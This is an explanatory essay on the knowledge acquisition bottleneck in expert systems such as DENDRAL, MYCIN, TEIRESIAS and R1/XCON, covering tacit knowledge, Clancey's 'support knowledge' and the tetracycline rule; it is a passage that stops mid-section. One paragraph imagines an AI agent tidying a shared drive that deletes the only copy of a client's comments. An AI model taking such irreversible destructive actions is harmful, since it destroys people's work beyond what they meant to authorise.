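# The knowledge acquisition bottleneck in expert systems and what it shows about writing down tacit constraints

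## What was the knowledge acquisition bottleneck?

Builders of expert systems used the term "knowledge acquisition bottleneck" for the difficulty of getting knowledge out of specialists and into a program. An expert system is a program that gives specialist advice, such as which drug to give a patient with an infection, by applying written knowledge, usually in the form of if-then rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, builders found that this difficulty limited how fast they could build a system and how far they could extend it.

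Much of the early evidence comes from Stanford University's Heuristic Programming Project, especially its programs DENDRAL and MYCIN. DENDRAL, begun in 1965, inferred the structure of organic molecules, mainly from the readings of a mass spectrometer, which bombards a sample with electrons and records the fragments. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls it the world's first expert system. MYCIN, which followed in the early 1970s, asked a physician about a patient with a blood infection or meningitis, then printed a likely diagnosis and a recommended course of antibiotics.

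### The parts of an expert system

*The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, which opens the 1984 book on MYCIN edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, describes the two main parts of an expert system like MYCIN. The knowledge base holds the facts and rules about the subject, and the inference engine applies them to a case. A user interface takes in the details of the case and displays the advice, and other subprograms explain the reasoning or help people add rules.

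Most of MYCIN's medicine sat in the rules, and a single rule was small. *Knowledge Engineering*, another chapter of the same book, reproduces a session with the 1974 version in which a user typed a new rule in something close to English and the program printed its own version back for approval. This became Rule 200:

| Clause | What it means |
|---|---|
| IF the site of the culture is blood | The laboratory grew the organism from a blood sample. Blood is normally sterile, so bacteria there are more worrying than bacteria from the skin or throat, unless something contaminated the sample. |
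| and the stain of the organism is gramneg | A standard dye test, the Gram stain, sorts bacteria into two large groups. This organism is in the gram-negative group. |
| and the morphology is rod | Under the microscope the organism is rod-shaped. |
| and the aerobicity is anaerobic | The organism grows without oxygen. |
| and the portal of entry is GI | The physician thinks it entered the body's tissues from the gut (the gastrointestinal tract). |
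| THEN there is strongly suggestive evidence (.9) for bacteroides | The organism probably belongs to *Bacteroides*, a group of bacteria that live in the gut. |

Physicians need rules of this kind because a laboratory usually takes one to two days, or longer, to identify an organism for certain, and a very ill patient cannot wait that long for treatment. The results for stain, shape and response to oxygen come back sooner, and Rule 200 uses them to make an informed guess about which organism it is.

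The .9 is a certainty factor, which *Details of the Consultation System* defines as a number from −1 to +1 that modifies the strength of an inference. In the recorded session, the user typed 9 when prompted for the certainty of the conclusion on a scale of 1 to 10. The figure is therefore a judgement and need not match how often such patients actually have *Bacteroides*. Rule 85 also applies to a gram-negative rod in the blood, but it requires that the patient's defences be weak, and it concludes with a certainty of only .6 that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. One patient could satisfy both rules, and MYCIN could then take both organisms into account when choosing drugs.

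MYCIN applied its rules by working backwards from a goal. To identify an organism, for example, it collected the rules whose THEN part named an identity, such as Rule 200, and tested their conditions. When it had no value for a condition, it looked for other rules that could supply one and tested their conditions in turn. If no rule could supply the value, it asked the physician. Because most conclusions were uncertain, it tried every relevant rule and accumulated the evidence, rather than stopping at the first rule that succeeded.

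According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, MYCIN made only the inferences that its rules stated explicitly. If no rule settled a value, the engine recorded it as unknown. Even a default assumption, to be used when there was no information to the contrary, needed its own rule. Anything a physician would take for granted was therefore missing from the program until someone added it.

### How the difficulty got its name

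The Stanford group learned to separate knowledge from the inference engine after problems with DENDRAL. In the earliest version, the programmers had written the atomic weight of carbon into a function called WEIGHT, so adding an element or isotope meant changing the function. Because computer memory was small, they gave the program only as much knowledge as they thought it would need, but new test cases kept exposing gaps. The team then moved simple facts out of the code and into data structures, where new entries were easy to add.

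*Knowledge Engineering* describes this as the group's first encounter with the problem of knowledge acquisition, which it defines as the transfer and transformation of problem-solving expertise from a source into a program. The source is usually a human expert, but can also be a textbook or experimental data. The account dates from 1984 and may be partly hindsight, but it cites a paper the DENDRAL team published in 1970.

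The MYCIN team reported that keeping the knowledge separate from the engine made acquisition easier, though less than they had hoped. Entering Rule 200 took five short lines and a number. Once entering rules was that simple, the team turned to deciding what the rules should contain, which remained slow.

Edward Feigenbaum, who had started DENDRAL with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, did most to turn this experience into a doctrine. The interviewer in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Edward Feigenbaum* (2007) introduces him as "the father of expert systems". In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) wrote that the acquisition of domain knowledge "was the bottleneck problem" in building programs for practical use. He mentioned this in passing, as one of two reasons the group had built another program, META-DENDRAL, which inferred rules of mass spectrometry from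 the spectra of known molecules so that chemists did not have to supply them. Its rules rivalled those the group had obtained from experts. But it needed spectra for which chemists already knew the right answer, and many trades keep no comparable records of solved cases.

Feigenbaum put the point more strongly in a 1980 Stanford report, calling knowledge acquisition the critical bottleneck. By then, the people who questioned experts and turned their answers into a knowledge base were called knowledge engineers. Feigenbaum recalled that the British researcher Donald Michie had described DENDRAL in 1968 as "epistemological engineering". Feigenbaum found the phrase clever but unpronounceable, and said he had simplified it to "knowledge engineering".

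### Why it mattered so much

The bottleneck worried Feigenbaum's group more than an ordinary programming delay would have. They believed that a program solves hard problems mainly because it holds a specialist's knowledge, and that the generality or cleverness of its inference method matters much less. As Feigenbaum put it, "In the knowledge is the power." Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg had argued in 1971 that general problem-solvers were too weak to serve as the basis of high-performance systems. They observed that people are no different, since a chess master is unlikely to be an expert in algebra or in reading mass spectra.

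DENDRAL's record supported them. Working from instrument data, it rivalled human experts only on the few molecular families for which chemists had given it specialist knowledge. Within those families, it was usually faster and more accurate than the experts. On one difficult problem, its knowledge of mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million candidate structures. The group then added a simple theory for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance data from a second instrument, and only the correct structure remained. The group got this kind of result dozens of times, though the second instrument's data was partly responsible, since the theory would have been useless without it.

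The reuse of MYCIN's engine was another reason to think that acquiring knowledge was the bottleneck. When the group began PUFF, a program for diagnosing lung disease, they copied MYCIN, removed the rules about infections and kept the rest. If the same engine works for both infections and lung disease, then most of the remaining work for each new subject is obtaining the knowledge, and that work limits how fast the program can be built.

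Feigenbaum presented the primacy of knowledge as a hypothesis from experience, and the experience he described came mostly from narrow scientific and medical tasks. Almost fifty years later, King still names it as the central insight of expert systems, but in a milder form, in which intelligence depends on extensive, explicit knowledge of a field as well as on general inference.

### What experts know and what they can list

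Feigenbaum argued in 1977 that even a willing expert is a slow source because much of what he knows is private, and he is unable to share it: "He knows more than he is aware of knowing." Most of this knowledge consists of good guesses and good practice, which textbooks leave out. Feigenbaum took the long apprenticeships of doctoral students and hospital interns as a sign of this, since nobody would need them if the masters' books contained what the masters knew.

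The second claim is that another person, or sometimes the expert alone, can uncover this private knowledge through painstaking analysis in the context of many highly specific problems. Quoting the first claim without the second makes Feigenbaum sound far more pessimistic than he was. He was recruiting people for a new profession whose purpose was to uncover this knowledge.

*The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* records that it was "totally useless" to ask the collaborating physicians to tell the MYCIN team all that they knew. Usable facts began to emerge, one at a time, when the team instead discussed particular difficult patients and pressed the physicians to justify each question or decision. The physicians could then easily read and criticise the resulting rules, even though they had been unable to state them when asked.

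The two accounts differ on the cause, however. Feigenbaum wrote that experts are unable to share what they know. The MYCIN team wrote that their physicians were not used to dissecting their own reasoning, which sounds more like a lack of practice. The difference matters because practice and good questions can solve the second problem but might never solve the first. Both accounts are recollections rather than experimental results, from people who had built a few systems and seen the same thing happen each time. Neither account offers a way to tell when the questioning is complete. Discussing cases brings out the knowledge those cases require, so an expert who has discussed a hundred patients may still have knowledge that only the next patient would bring out.

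The knowledge that the physicians had but could not list is usually called tacit knowledge. A person uses tacit knowledge without stating it, and perhaps without being able to state it. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who held that we can know more than we can tell. The definition includes "perhaps" so that it covers both explanations above.

### From specialist rules to background constraints

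Feigenbaum hoped that such programs would eventually spare their users from spelling everything out. He imagined a scale of instructions. At one end, the user tells the computer step by step how to do a job. At the other, the user says only what he wants, with some vagueness and even some error, and relies on an "intelligent agent" that uses knowledge of the user's world to understand his intent and fill in the rest.

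People now give roughly this kind of instruction to AI agents, AI systems that take actions towards a goal, such as editing files or using websites. Suppose a manager asks an agent to tidy the team's shared drive. The agent merges duplicate folders, gives the files consistent names and deletes what look like old drafts. One of the drafts was the only surviving copy of a client's comments. A new colleague given the same instruction would probably have left that file alone or asked somebody. The manager had not told the agent to do this because it did not seem necessary to say.

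"Do not delete the only copy of a file" is a background constraint, a condition that everyone expects an action to respect but nobody states. Other background constraints on the shared drive are that the agent should not rename a spreadsheet that a colleague's monthly report looks up by name, or make a private folder visible to the whole company while moving it. We could easily add more, and it is hard to say when the list would be complete. DENDRAL's programmers were in a similar position when they gave their program only what they thought it would need.

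The comparison is not exact, because MYCIN contained only the medicine that people had put into it, whereas today's agents run on language models, AI systems that learn a great deal from large amounts of text without anyone entering it as rules. An agent may well have learned that the only copy of something is precious. But the person giving the instruction still has to decide what to write down and what to leave to the agent, without fully seeing what he or she is taking for granted. Specialists could not list the rules of their own trade when asked, and Feigenbaum's first claim suggests that any list of what an AI agent must not disturb will also have gaps its writers cannot see. His second claim suggests that patient work on particular cases would close many of those gaps.

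## How did engineers get rules out of experts, and what slowed them down?

In the MYCIN project, the painstaking work on cases that Feigenbaum described followed a fixed routine. It could start only after the knowledge engineer and the physicians had settled what the program would reason about, such as infections, cultures and organisms, and how these were related. *Knowledge Engineering* describes this opening stage as the most difficult. The engineer had to help the physicians organise their medical knowledge while knowing far less medicine than they did. Rules then came quickly for a while, followed by a long period of testing and repair.

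### MYCIN's six-step cycle

The testing and repair went round a loop:

1. The expert told the knowledge engineer which rule to add or change.
2. The engineer edited the knowledge base.
3. The engineer reran some old cases to see whether the change had upset anything.
4. If an old case now came out wrong, the engineer talked it over with the expert, and they went back to step 1.
5. The expert tried the revised program on new cases until something went wrong.
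6. If a substantial number of new cases passed, they stopped. Otherwise they went back to step 1.

Steps 2 and 3 are clerical, and the team sped them up with ordinary software. They built an indexed library of test cases, ran it overnight and had the computer record any advice that a change had altered. Steps 1 and 5 depend on the expert, who has to spot a fault and say what would correct it. In step 6, the team had to judge how many cases were enough.

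The team saw the slowness of this loop as one of the key problems in building an expert system. Yet they spent much of their time, particularly in the early years, on work outside it. The physicians kept suggesting new kinds of knowledge that the program could not yet handle, and the programmers had to change the code to make it run efficiently, or at all. They also spent a lot of time trying to understand how the physicians approached diagnosis and treatment in general.

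*Research on Expert Systems* (Buchanan, 1981) cites Donald Michie's estimate that the knowledge base of another system, AL/X, grew by about two rules a week, including time spent finding and correcting errors. Buchanan thought MYCIN's pace was comparable, though its 450 rules in two years work out to about four a week.

### TEIRESIAS and the missing rule

Where every correction had to go through a programmer, one way to speed up the loop was to let the expert make corrections directly. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Randall Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped an expert trace a wrong conclusion back to the rule, or missing rule, that caused it.

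In the December 1975 session that Davis reproduces, MYCIN concluded that a patient's blood infection was probably caused by *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that two other bacteria, a *Klebsiella* and a *Proteus*, were missing.

TEIRESIAS started from a wrong answer and printed the rule behind it. Rule 184 gives weak evidence (.3) that an organism is *Pseudomonas* if it is a gram-negative rod that can grow with or without oxygen and its category is not known. The expert accepted the rule but objected that the category should have been known in this case. It was Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*.

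TEIRESIAS then printed the two existing rules that might have established that category and marked the condition at which each had failed. One applied to meningitis in very young babies, and the other required that the patient had caught the infection in hospital. The expert confirmed that both rules were correct and should have failed for this patient. A rule therefore had to be missing, and TEIRESIAS asked the expert to supply it.

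The expert typed that if the infection is a primary bacteremia (an infection of the blood itself) and the culture came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence of .8 for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS interpreted English largely by matching keywords. It turned the two conditions into four, and the expert needed several commands to correct them. The program then compared the new rule with a statistical summary of the existing ones, in which rules about an organism's category that mention the site and the infection usually also mention where the organism entered the body. TEIRESIAS therefore proposed a third condition, entry through the gut, which the expert had already reported for this patient. The expert agreed, and the rule became Rule 383. When TEIRESIAS reran the case, the results no longer included *Pseudomonas* and now included both missing bacteria.

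The MYCIN team already knew that physicians revealed more when asked about particular cases than when asked in general terms. TEIRESIAS narrowed the request further. The expert could see all the facts and rules behind one mistake and only had to say what would have prevented it. Davis thought this could draw out knowledge that nobody had isolated and stated as a rule.

The session is weak evidence for that last claim. Davis had created the fault by deleting an existing rule, so somebody had already put the missing knowledge into words. The record of Rule 383 also lists its author as "Dr. Davis", which suggests that the expert at the keyboard was the designer of TEIRESIAS. The infectious disease specialists who worked with the MYCIN team never used the whole program routinely, although the team considered the experiment highly successful.

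Davis acknowledged that the method suited the later stages of a project, when a fault might really come from one or two missing rules. Early on, whole areas of the subject are missing, and the knowledge base contains too little to give the expert any context. TEIRESIAS also could not determine how much was still missing. It could rank topics by the number and strength of their rules and prompt the expert to add to the weakest, but three or four rules may fully cover one topic while a hundred are too few for another. Davis saw no easy way to work out from a knowledge base's contents alone what it lacks.

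### Two assumptions that did not hold

The MYCIN team had assumed that rules were independent enough for an expert to write a new one without looking at the others. They found that some experts did better when they could see similar rules, mainly because of the certainty factors. Experts find it hard to decide in isolation whether a finding deserves .6 or .8, but easier to judge that it is stronger evidence than one finding and weaker than another. To make that comparison, they need to see the rules about those other findings.

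They had also assumed that experts could ignore how the engine applied the rules and combined their certainties. Rule 383 shows why this was too optimistic. Although it does not mention *Pseudomonas*, it removed *Pseudomonas* from the results because Rule 184 works only when the category is unknown, and the engine looks for the category before it tests that condition. Once the engine had the category, another rule that had previously failed succeeded and added *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*. A physician reading Rule 383 alone could judge whether it was medically sound but could not have predicted either effect.

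Software could catch some of the interactions between rules. EMYCIN, the reusable version of MYCIN's engine, compared each new rule with existing rules about the same attribute. It reported direct contradictions and rules that merely repeated another rule with extra conditions. But Davis pointed out that when rules are uncertain, it is often unclear what would count as an inconsistency. Ripple-down rules, a later method, limit the side effects of a correction by storing it as an exception to the rule that gave the wrong answer.

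Both difficulties came from the notation the physicians had to learn, not from knowledge that was hard to put into words. The effect of each rule depended on several hundred others and on the order in which the machine consulted them. Programmers face the same difficulty in any large program.

### Quick projects and slow ones

The work went quickly for PUFF, a lung disease program that reused MYCIN's engine. Feigenbaum reports that engineers at Stanford and a lung specialist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco drew its first 55 rules from 100 cases they had chosen to cover the range of diseases. No medical textbook contained these rules. Testing exposed gaps and inconsistencies that sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated the specialist, but the team removed most of them by running more cases.

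They then tested PUFF on 150 cases they had not used before. Its diagnoses matched the expert's in about 90 to 100% of comparisons, depending on the disease and on whether a match required the same degree of severity or allowed a difference of one degree. All this took under 50 hours with the expert and under 20 weeks of engineers' work. At 40 hours a week, the engineers' upper limit is 800 hours, sixteen times the expert's.

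Conditions were favourable for PUFF. The data came from a standard test, there were few possible diagnoses, the hospital had plenty of past cases, and the inference engine already existed. PUFF is good evidence that engineers can draw out an expert's unwritten knowledge quickly under these conditions, but we can't infer much from it about how long the work takes elsewhere.

R1 also began quickly. It checked orders for VAX computers at Digital Equipment Corporation, added any missing parts, and worked out where the 90 or so components of a typical machine should go. Digital let customers choose their own components, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. John McDermott, in *The Formative Years*, dates the start to December 1978. He spent several days at Digital, where an engineer had already divided the job into smaller tasks, and took away two manuals full of detail. By April 1979 there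 was a prototype of about 250 rules that configured simple orders correctly.

McDermott guessed that the prototype had about half the knowledge it needed. By September it had 750 rules, so the special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. Most of the new rules came from mistakes. When an expert objected to a configuration, the conversation usually produced a rule to correct the mistake and several others that the expert associated with the same situation.

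In the autumn, six experts checked R1's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital put the program to work in January 1980 and expected it would soon get at least 90% of orders right. Instead, from May to December, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders. McDermott thought R1 had processed too few of the possible orders, and its knowledge was still very incomplete.

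It kept growing for years under the name XCON. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that Digital had by then put over 50 person-years into expanding it from about 700 rules to about 3,500. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives a figure of 6,200 rules after seven years, with about half of them changing every year. That would mean altering some 60 rules a week just to keep up. The program performed well enough but was becoming harder to change, and Digital was designing a new rule language for its successor.

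Buchanan reports that INTERNIST, a program for diagnosis across internal medicine, covered about 500 diagnoses after more than ten years of work by a full-time expert internist and several colleagues and students. Even with that much work, its builders had chosen breadth over depth and recorded fairly shallow links between diseases and their signs.

The figures allow a rough comparison of pace.

| Project | What the builders produced | Reported effort | Approximate pace |
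|---|---|---|---|
| PUFF, first version | 55 rules | Under 20 person-weeks of engineering | At least 3 rules per person-week |
| R1, to its validation in late 1979 | 750 rules | Under one person-year | At least 14 rules per person-week |
| XCON, 1980 to 1986 | About 2,800 further rules | Over 50 person-years | At most 1 rule per person-week |
| INTERNIST | About 500 diagnoses | Over ten years for one internist, plus helpers | At most 1 diagnosis per week of the internist's time |

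The rows are not strictly comparable, because a rule in one system may hold more than a rule in another, and net growth leaves out rewritten or deleted rules. The two R1 rows make a better comparison because they concern the same program. Its pace fell at least tenfold after the first year. Part of the reason may be that the easy knowledge came first and the experts found the rest harder to supply. The program also now had to serve working factories, and Digital kept changing its computers.

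XCON was still worth the effort. By 1986 it configured more than 97% of VAX-11 orders, and Digital reportedly recovered the system's development cost every few months. The bottleneck made such a system expensive, but a company with enough orders could afford it.

Famous systems are a poor sample of ordinary projects, so they cannot show how common the difficulty was. Gaines (2000), in *Knowledge Science and Technology*, looks at the field more broadly after fifteen years of workshops on knowledge acquisition. Expert systems still succeeded at particular tasks. One at the drug company Eli Lilly took over monitoring fermentation tanks from a specialist, saving him 40 hours a month, and paged him or an assistant when it detected a problem or its result was uncertain. But the large-scale transfer of expertise that had excited industry in the 1980s had not happened.

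### What the builders blamed

Experts were scarce, and the work took a lot of their time. Buchanan considered the availability of a willing expert one of the most critical questions in choosing a project, and Bobrow and colleagues advised against using anyone with only a mild interest in the problem. Checking rules could take as long as explaining them. The six experts who validated R1 spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the other 48. The total of about 58 hours was more than the PUFF team needed with its expert to obtain all 55 rules.

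Vocabulary also caused delays. Specialists talking to a programmer naturally use the words they would use with any novice, and *Knowledge Engineering* warns that these words are probably inadequate for solving problems at an expert's level. The engineer therefore had to learn enough of the subject to ask better questions, while the expert learned how the program stored its knowledge. Both became faster as they learned.

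The format of the rules was another obstacle. Buchanan thought experts would inevitably come up with relations that were awkward to express in whatever framework the designers had picked. A clever programmer could always encode them, but a knowledge base full of such tricks soon became unmanageable. R1 had a milder form of this problem. When McDermott's group rewrote it in an improved language in 1980, the 750 rules shrank to about 500. Some of the old rules had only worked around the limits of the earlier language. About 150 disappeared because the group removed duplicates, found simpler methods or replaced several special rules with a general one. The rewriting took four person-months, more than the original prototype had taken.

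Experts also differed from one another. The oil services company Schlumberger built a program, the Dipmeter Advisor, to interpret measurements of the tilt of rock layers in a borehole. Late in the project, the team learned that their expert worked in a very different style from many others in the field. At Xerox, the builders of Pride, a program for designing the paper path in copiers, found the knowledge spread among different engineers. Some could produce good designs but could not analyse them, while others mainly analysed colleagues' designs. Using several experts was also difficult, because neither the knowledge engineer nor the software could catch subtle conflicts between their contributions. Buchanan concluded that for the time being a single expert had to coordinate each knowledge base.

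Sometimes the subject changed faster than anyone could write it down. Bobrow and colleagues describe another Xerox project, a program to diagnose faults in a computer disk unit that took up 30 to 50% of a repair group's resources. After three months' work on a prototype, the project paused for another three. By the time it resumed, the company had replaced the disk with a simpler one, and the knowledge was worthless. Digital had the same problem continuously. Wright (1993) cites its estimate that 40 to 50% of R1's product knowledge changed each year, and says the system's most serious drawback was the effort of keeping the rules current and consistent. Polit, writing from inside Digital in *R1 And Beyond*, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Most of the engineers who took over XCON knew little about AI and needed about a year and much help from its creators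 before they could maintain it.

The experts also had knowledge that they did not produce when asked. In the first version of R1, McDermott wrote two of the subtasks as fixed procedures because the experts swore that everything relevant was "on the table". They were wrong, and the rewritten version needed about 25 rules in place of those procedures. McDermott came to think that experts could supply such knowledge only when they saw from the program's mistakes what it lacked.

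The builders' preferred ways of eliciting rules reflect this experience. Bobrow and colleagues recommended watching experts solve real problems over asking them to describe how they do it. Before writing any code, the Pride team compiled a document of more than 20 dense pages, with over 100 pages of appendices, and had the experts correct it. The knowledge engineers then tried to design new paper paths by following the document to the letter, which exposed steps the experts had been applying without mentioning. These are practitioners' judgements about what worked, and they did not measure how much the same expert would have produced under each method.

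### How much of the delay was about articulation?

R1's records come closest to answering this question because its maintainers sorted reported problems by cause. The reports from 1980 fell fairly evenly into five groups: wrong component descriptions in the database, incorrect rules, missing rules, mistakes in entering the order, and mistakes by the person who filed the report. Only the missing rules, about a fifth of the problems, clearly involve knowledge that no one had supplied. Some of the incorrect rules may also have lacked a condition that an expert took for granted. The database errors arose because Digital had no single source for the eight to ten facts R1 needed about each of 420 components. Collecting those facts took about three person-months.

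The growth in R1's rules is further evidence of this. Between June and December 1980, R1 gained about 350 rules. About 100 added knowledge that problem reports had shown was missing, and the other 250 gave the program new abilities, such as planning where the cabinets would stand in a customer's room. For the longer period to 1986, Bobrow and colleagues attribute a little under 40% of the added rules to major refinements of the knowledge and another 10% to minor ones. The remaining half dealt with new types of computer or extended the task.

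On these figures, at most about half of R1's later rules could have come from knowledge that the experts had failed to state. The true share is probably much smaller, since a refinement may equally follow from a new product or a programmer's error. Rule counts also leave out much of the work. In the Dipmeter Advisor, the user interface took up 42% of the program and the knowledge base 22%. Most of the work on these systems therefore looks like the ordinary work of building and maintaining large software in a changing business. However, rule counts are only a rough guide to hours, because a rule that takes a week of questioning to discover counts the same as one copied from a manual.

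The experts' difficulty in putting their knowledge into words had more effect on how the work had to proceed. If they had been able to list what they knew, the engineers could have written a specification, built the program and tested it once. Instead, the engineers had to build an incomplete program, see where it failed and ask the experts again. They kept doing this after the program was in use, when failures did more harm and the people who noticed them were no longer the experts who had supplied the rules.

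Some of the work that R1's maintainers counted as new abilities also began with something nobody had said. One of the main reasons for building R1 was to have it add any necessary parts missing from an order, and it did. In July 1980, a manager at one of Digital's plants complained that this made the program less useful. About a fifth of the orders arrived incomplete, and the plant would assemble what it could from the listed parts while asking the customer about the rest. R1's diagrams included parts nobody had ordered, so the technicians could not build from them. The complaint shocked McDermott. Everyone at the plant could have explained the practice if asked, and the fix took about 50 rules and less than a month of one person's work.

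## What did the experts' written rules leave out?

William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, discovered how much the rules left out when he tried to teach medical students with them. Clancey (1982), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, notes that MYCIN had done well in several formal evaluations, so its rules looked like good teaching material. His teaching program, GUIDON, was running by early 1979. It kept MYCIN's rules unchanged and added about 200 tutoring rules, such as when to ask the student for a hypothesis. The student worked through a patient's case, and GUIDON compared the answers with MYCIN's conclusions.

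Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes an exchange that surprised him. A student suggested that a patient's infection might be due to *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis, and gave the patient's age, 34, as the reason. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*, but Clancey thought the student's answer was reasonable. MYCIN had a rule that named *Neisseria* for patients between 15 and 55. The rule also had other conditions that the program had not yet settled, and nothing in it marked age as the condition that suggested *Neisseria*.

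When MYCIN asked a question, the user could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer. Typing WHY again showed the rule that needed the first rule's conclusion, and so on up to the diagnosis. But the program could not justify the rules themselves, as Clancey points out in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, a chapter of the 1984 MYCIN book. The people who wrote the rules had seen no need to record how the parts of a rule fitted together.

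### The tetracycline rule

Clancey had run into this problem in his first months on the project. In April 1975 he wrote an essay titled "Why is the Tetracycline rule so difficult to understand?" The rule barred MYCIN from prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to patients under 8. Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* that he knew what all the words meant but could not see why the rule was correct.

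The 1993 article gives the age limit as 7, while the 1982 report and the 1984 chapter both give 8. The earlier texts are probably right, because a US warning label for this class of drugs also gives 8. The CDC, the US public health agency, dates that label to 1970.

Clancey set out the reasoning behind the rule as a chain:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds chemically in the child's growing bones, a process called chelation.
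3. The child's permanent teeth become discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The doctor should therefore not prescribe the drug.

MYCIN contained only the first and last steps of this chain. The steps between them are partly biology and partly a social judgement, since blackened teeth matter mainly because people dislike them.

Suppose a six-year-old has an infection that will probably be fatal without tetracycline. A doctor who knows that the rule against the drug protects children's teeth would break it, because saving the child's life matters more. MYCIN could not make this exception. Its rule did not mention teeth, so the program had nothing to weigh against the danger of the infection.

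The engineers could have added an exception for fatal infections that no other drug would cure, but that would have covered only an emergency somebody had thought of. Knowing the reason behind the rule also helps with cases that nobody has listed. For example, a doctor can work out that the reason no longer applies to an adult whose teeth have finished growing, without a separate rule for adults. Clancey uses the term "support knowledge" for the facts and purposes that justify a rule and show when someone should break it.

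It is hard to say how much support knowledge would be enough. The chain above leaves out how the drug binds, and Clancey observed that a fuller account would soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. At the other end of the chain, nobody feels the need to ask why people don't want black teeth. We are satisfied with an explanation once it reaches something we already accept, so a written reason also relies on things its writer left unstated.

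When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, so they were not simply holding the reasons back. Others answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they consciously went through. Clancey attributed this to the steps staying the same from one patient to the next. An experienced doctor can go straight from the child's age to the choice of drug, and working through the chemistry each time would only waste time.

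Doctors do face emergencies like the one in the example. Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease, kills more than 20% of untreated patients. Doxycycline, a newer tetracycline, is the recommended treatment at every age. In *Self-Reported Treatment Practices by Healthcare Providers Could Lead to Death*, Zientek, Dahlgren and colleagues analysed a 2012 survey of 1,503 US clinicians. For patients aged 8 and over, 80% chose doxycycline, but only 35% chose it for younger children. Even among pediatricians, only 51% did.

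The survey did not record the clinicians' reasons for their answers. But 58% of those who chose doxycycline for older patients did not choose it for children under 8, which suggests that the age rule influenced them. The drug's label had an exception for cases in which no other antibiotic would be effective, but it did not list Rocky Mountain spotted fever as such a case, so clinicians had to know that already.

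By then the reason for the rule had also stopped applying to doxycycline, though the 1970 warning had covered the whole tetracycline class. The CDC explains that doxycycline binds to calcium less readily than older tetracyclines do. In the CDC's own study, dentists examined children without knowing which had taken short courses of doxycycline before the age of 8, and found no difference in their teeth. *Risk of Permanent Dental Staining Following Exposure to Newer-Generation Tetracycline Derivatives*, a systematic review, also found a negligible risk from short courses, compared with historical estimates of 23% to 92% for older tetracyclines.

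So a human reader may not supply the missing reasons either. Clancey's doctor can break the rule only if he knows its purpose and recognises an exception when he faces one. Many of the clinicians in the survey seem either not to have known the purpose or not to have recognised the exception.

### What lay behind Rule 543

Clancey divided the missing knowledge into strategic, structural and support knowledge, and illustrated the division with a rule about steroids. Rule 543 applies when a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking corticosteroids, the laboratory has not yet found the organism, and the evidence of what it might be is only circumstantial. It concludes that the cause may be *E. coli* (.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (.1).

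| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | What it adds to Rule 543 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The plan for deciding which possibility or question to take up next | Early in a diagnosis, look for anything about the patient that widens the range of possible causes. |
| Structural | The categories that connect the general plan to particular medical facts | Taking steroids can make someone a "compromised host", a patient with weakened defences. In such patients, bacterial meningitis may have an unusual cause, such as these gram-negative rods. |
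| Support | The facts and purposes that justify the rule | Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection. |

MYCIN had no strategy for choosing among the possible organisms, so it tried the relevant rules in the order people had entered them. In one consultation it asked in turn about brain surgery, crowded housing, alcohol, infection in hospital, throat and ear infections, removal of the spleen, and burns. A physician would have grouped these questions around one suspected organism at a time. The knowledge base also lacked basic structural facts, such as the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

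The lack of support knowledge matters most when a patient is unusual. If someone with meningitis were taking a new drug that suppresses the immune system, as steroids do, a doctor who knows why steroids matter would suspect the same three organisms, but MYCIN would need another rule.

Clancey and his colleague Reed Letsinger then rebuilt MYCIN's knowledge as a new program, NEOMYCIN, which stored strategy and structure separately from the medical rules. It took many hours with the old rules' original authors to work out what the parts of the rules were for. Support knowledge proved harder to use. In a 1982 report, Clancey compared NEOMYCIN with DENDRAL and several other programs and found that none of them reasoned with support knowledge.

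A small demonstration program printed reasons for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. It described each condition in a rule as a step in the course of an infection, from the organism's entry into the body to the first symptoms. The reason it printed for a rule about alcoholism was that alcoholics may breathe in secretions that carry organisms from the mouth and throat to the lungs, and that their defences are weak. The reader still had to know that the bacterium in question normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels in the blood from the lungs to the lining of the brain.

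There were good practical reasons for leaving all this out. MYCIN performed well without it, and Clancey thought that a doctor who always reasoned from first principles would be inefficient at ordinary cases. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits, in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), complained that rules capture "only the surface behavior of experts", without the reasons for it. But they also reported that programs that reasoned about causes were impractically slow, even on fast computers, if they examined every case in detail. They favoured trying simple associations first and turning to causes only when the associations failed.

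### A fact hidden in the order of two conditions

Some of the missing knowledge affected MYCIN's behavior, although no rule stated it. Under Rule 535, if a patient has bacterial meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence of the organism, and the patient is over 17 and an alcoholic, then the cause may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (.3) or *E. coli* (.2). Clancey and Letsinger explain in *NEOMYCIN* that the age condition stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic.

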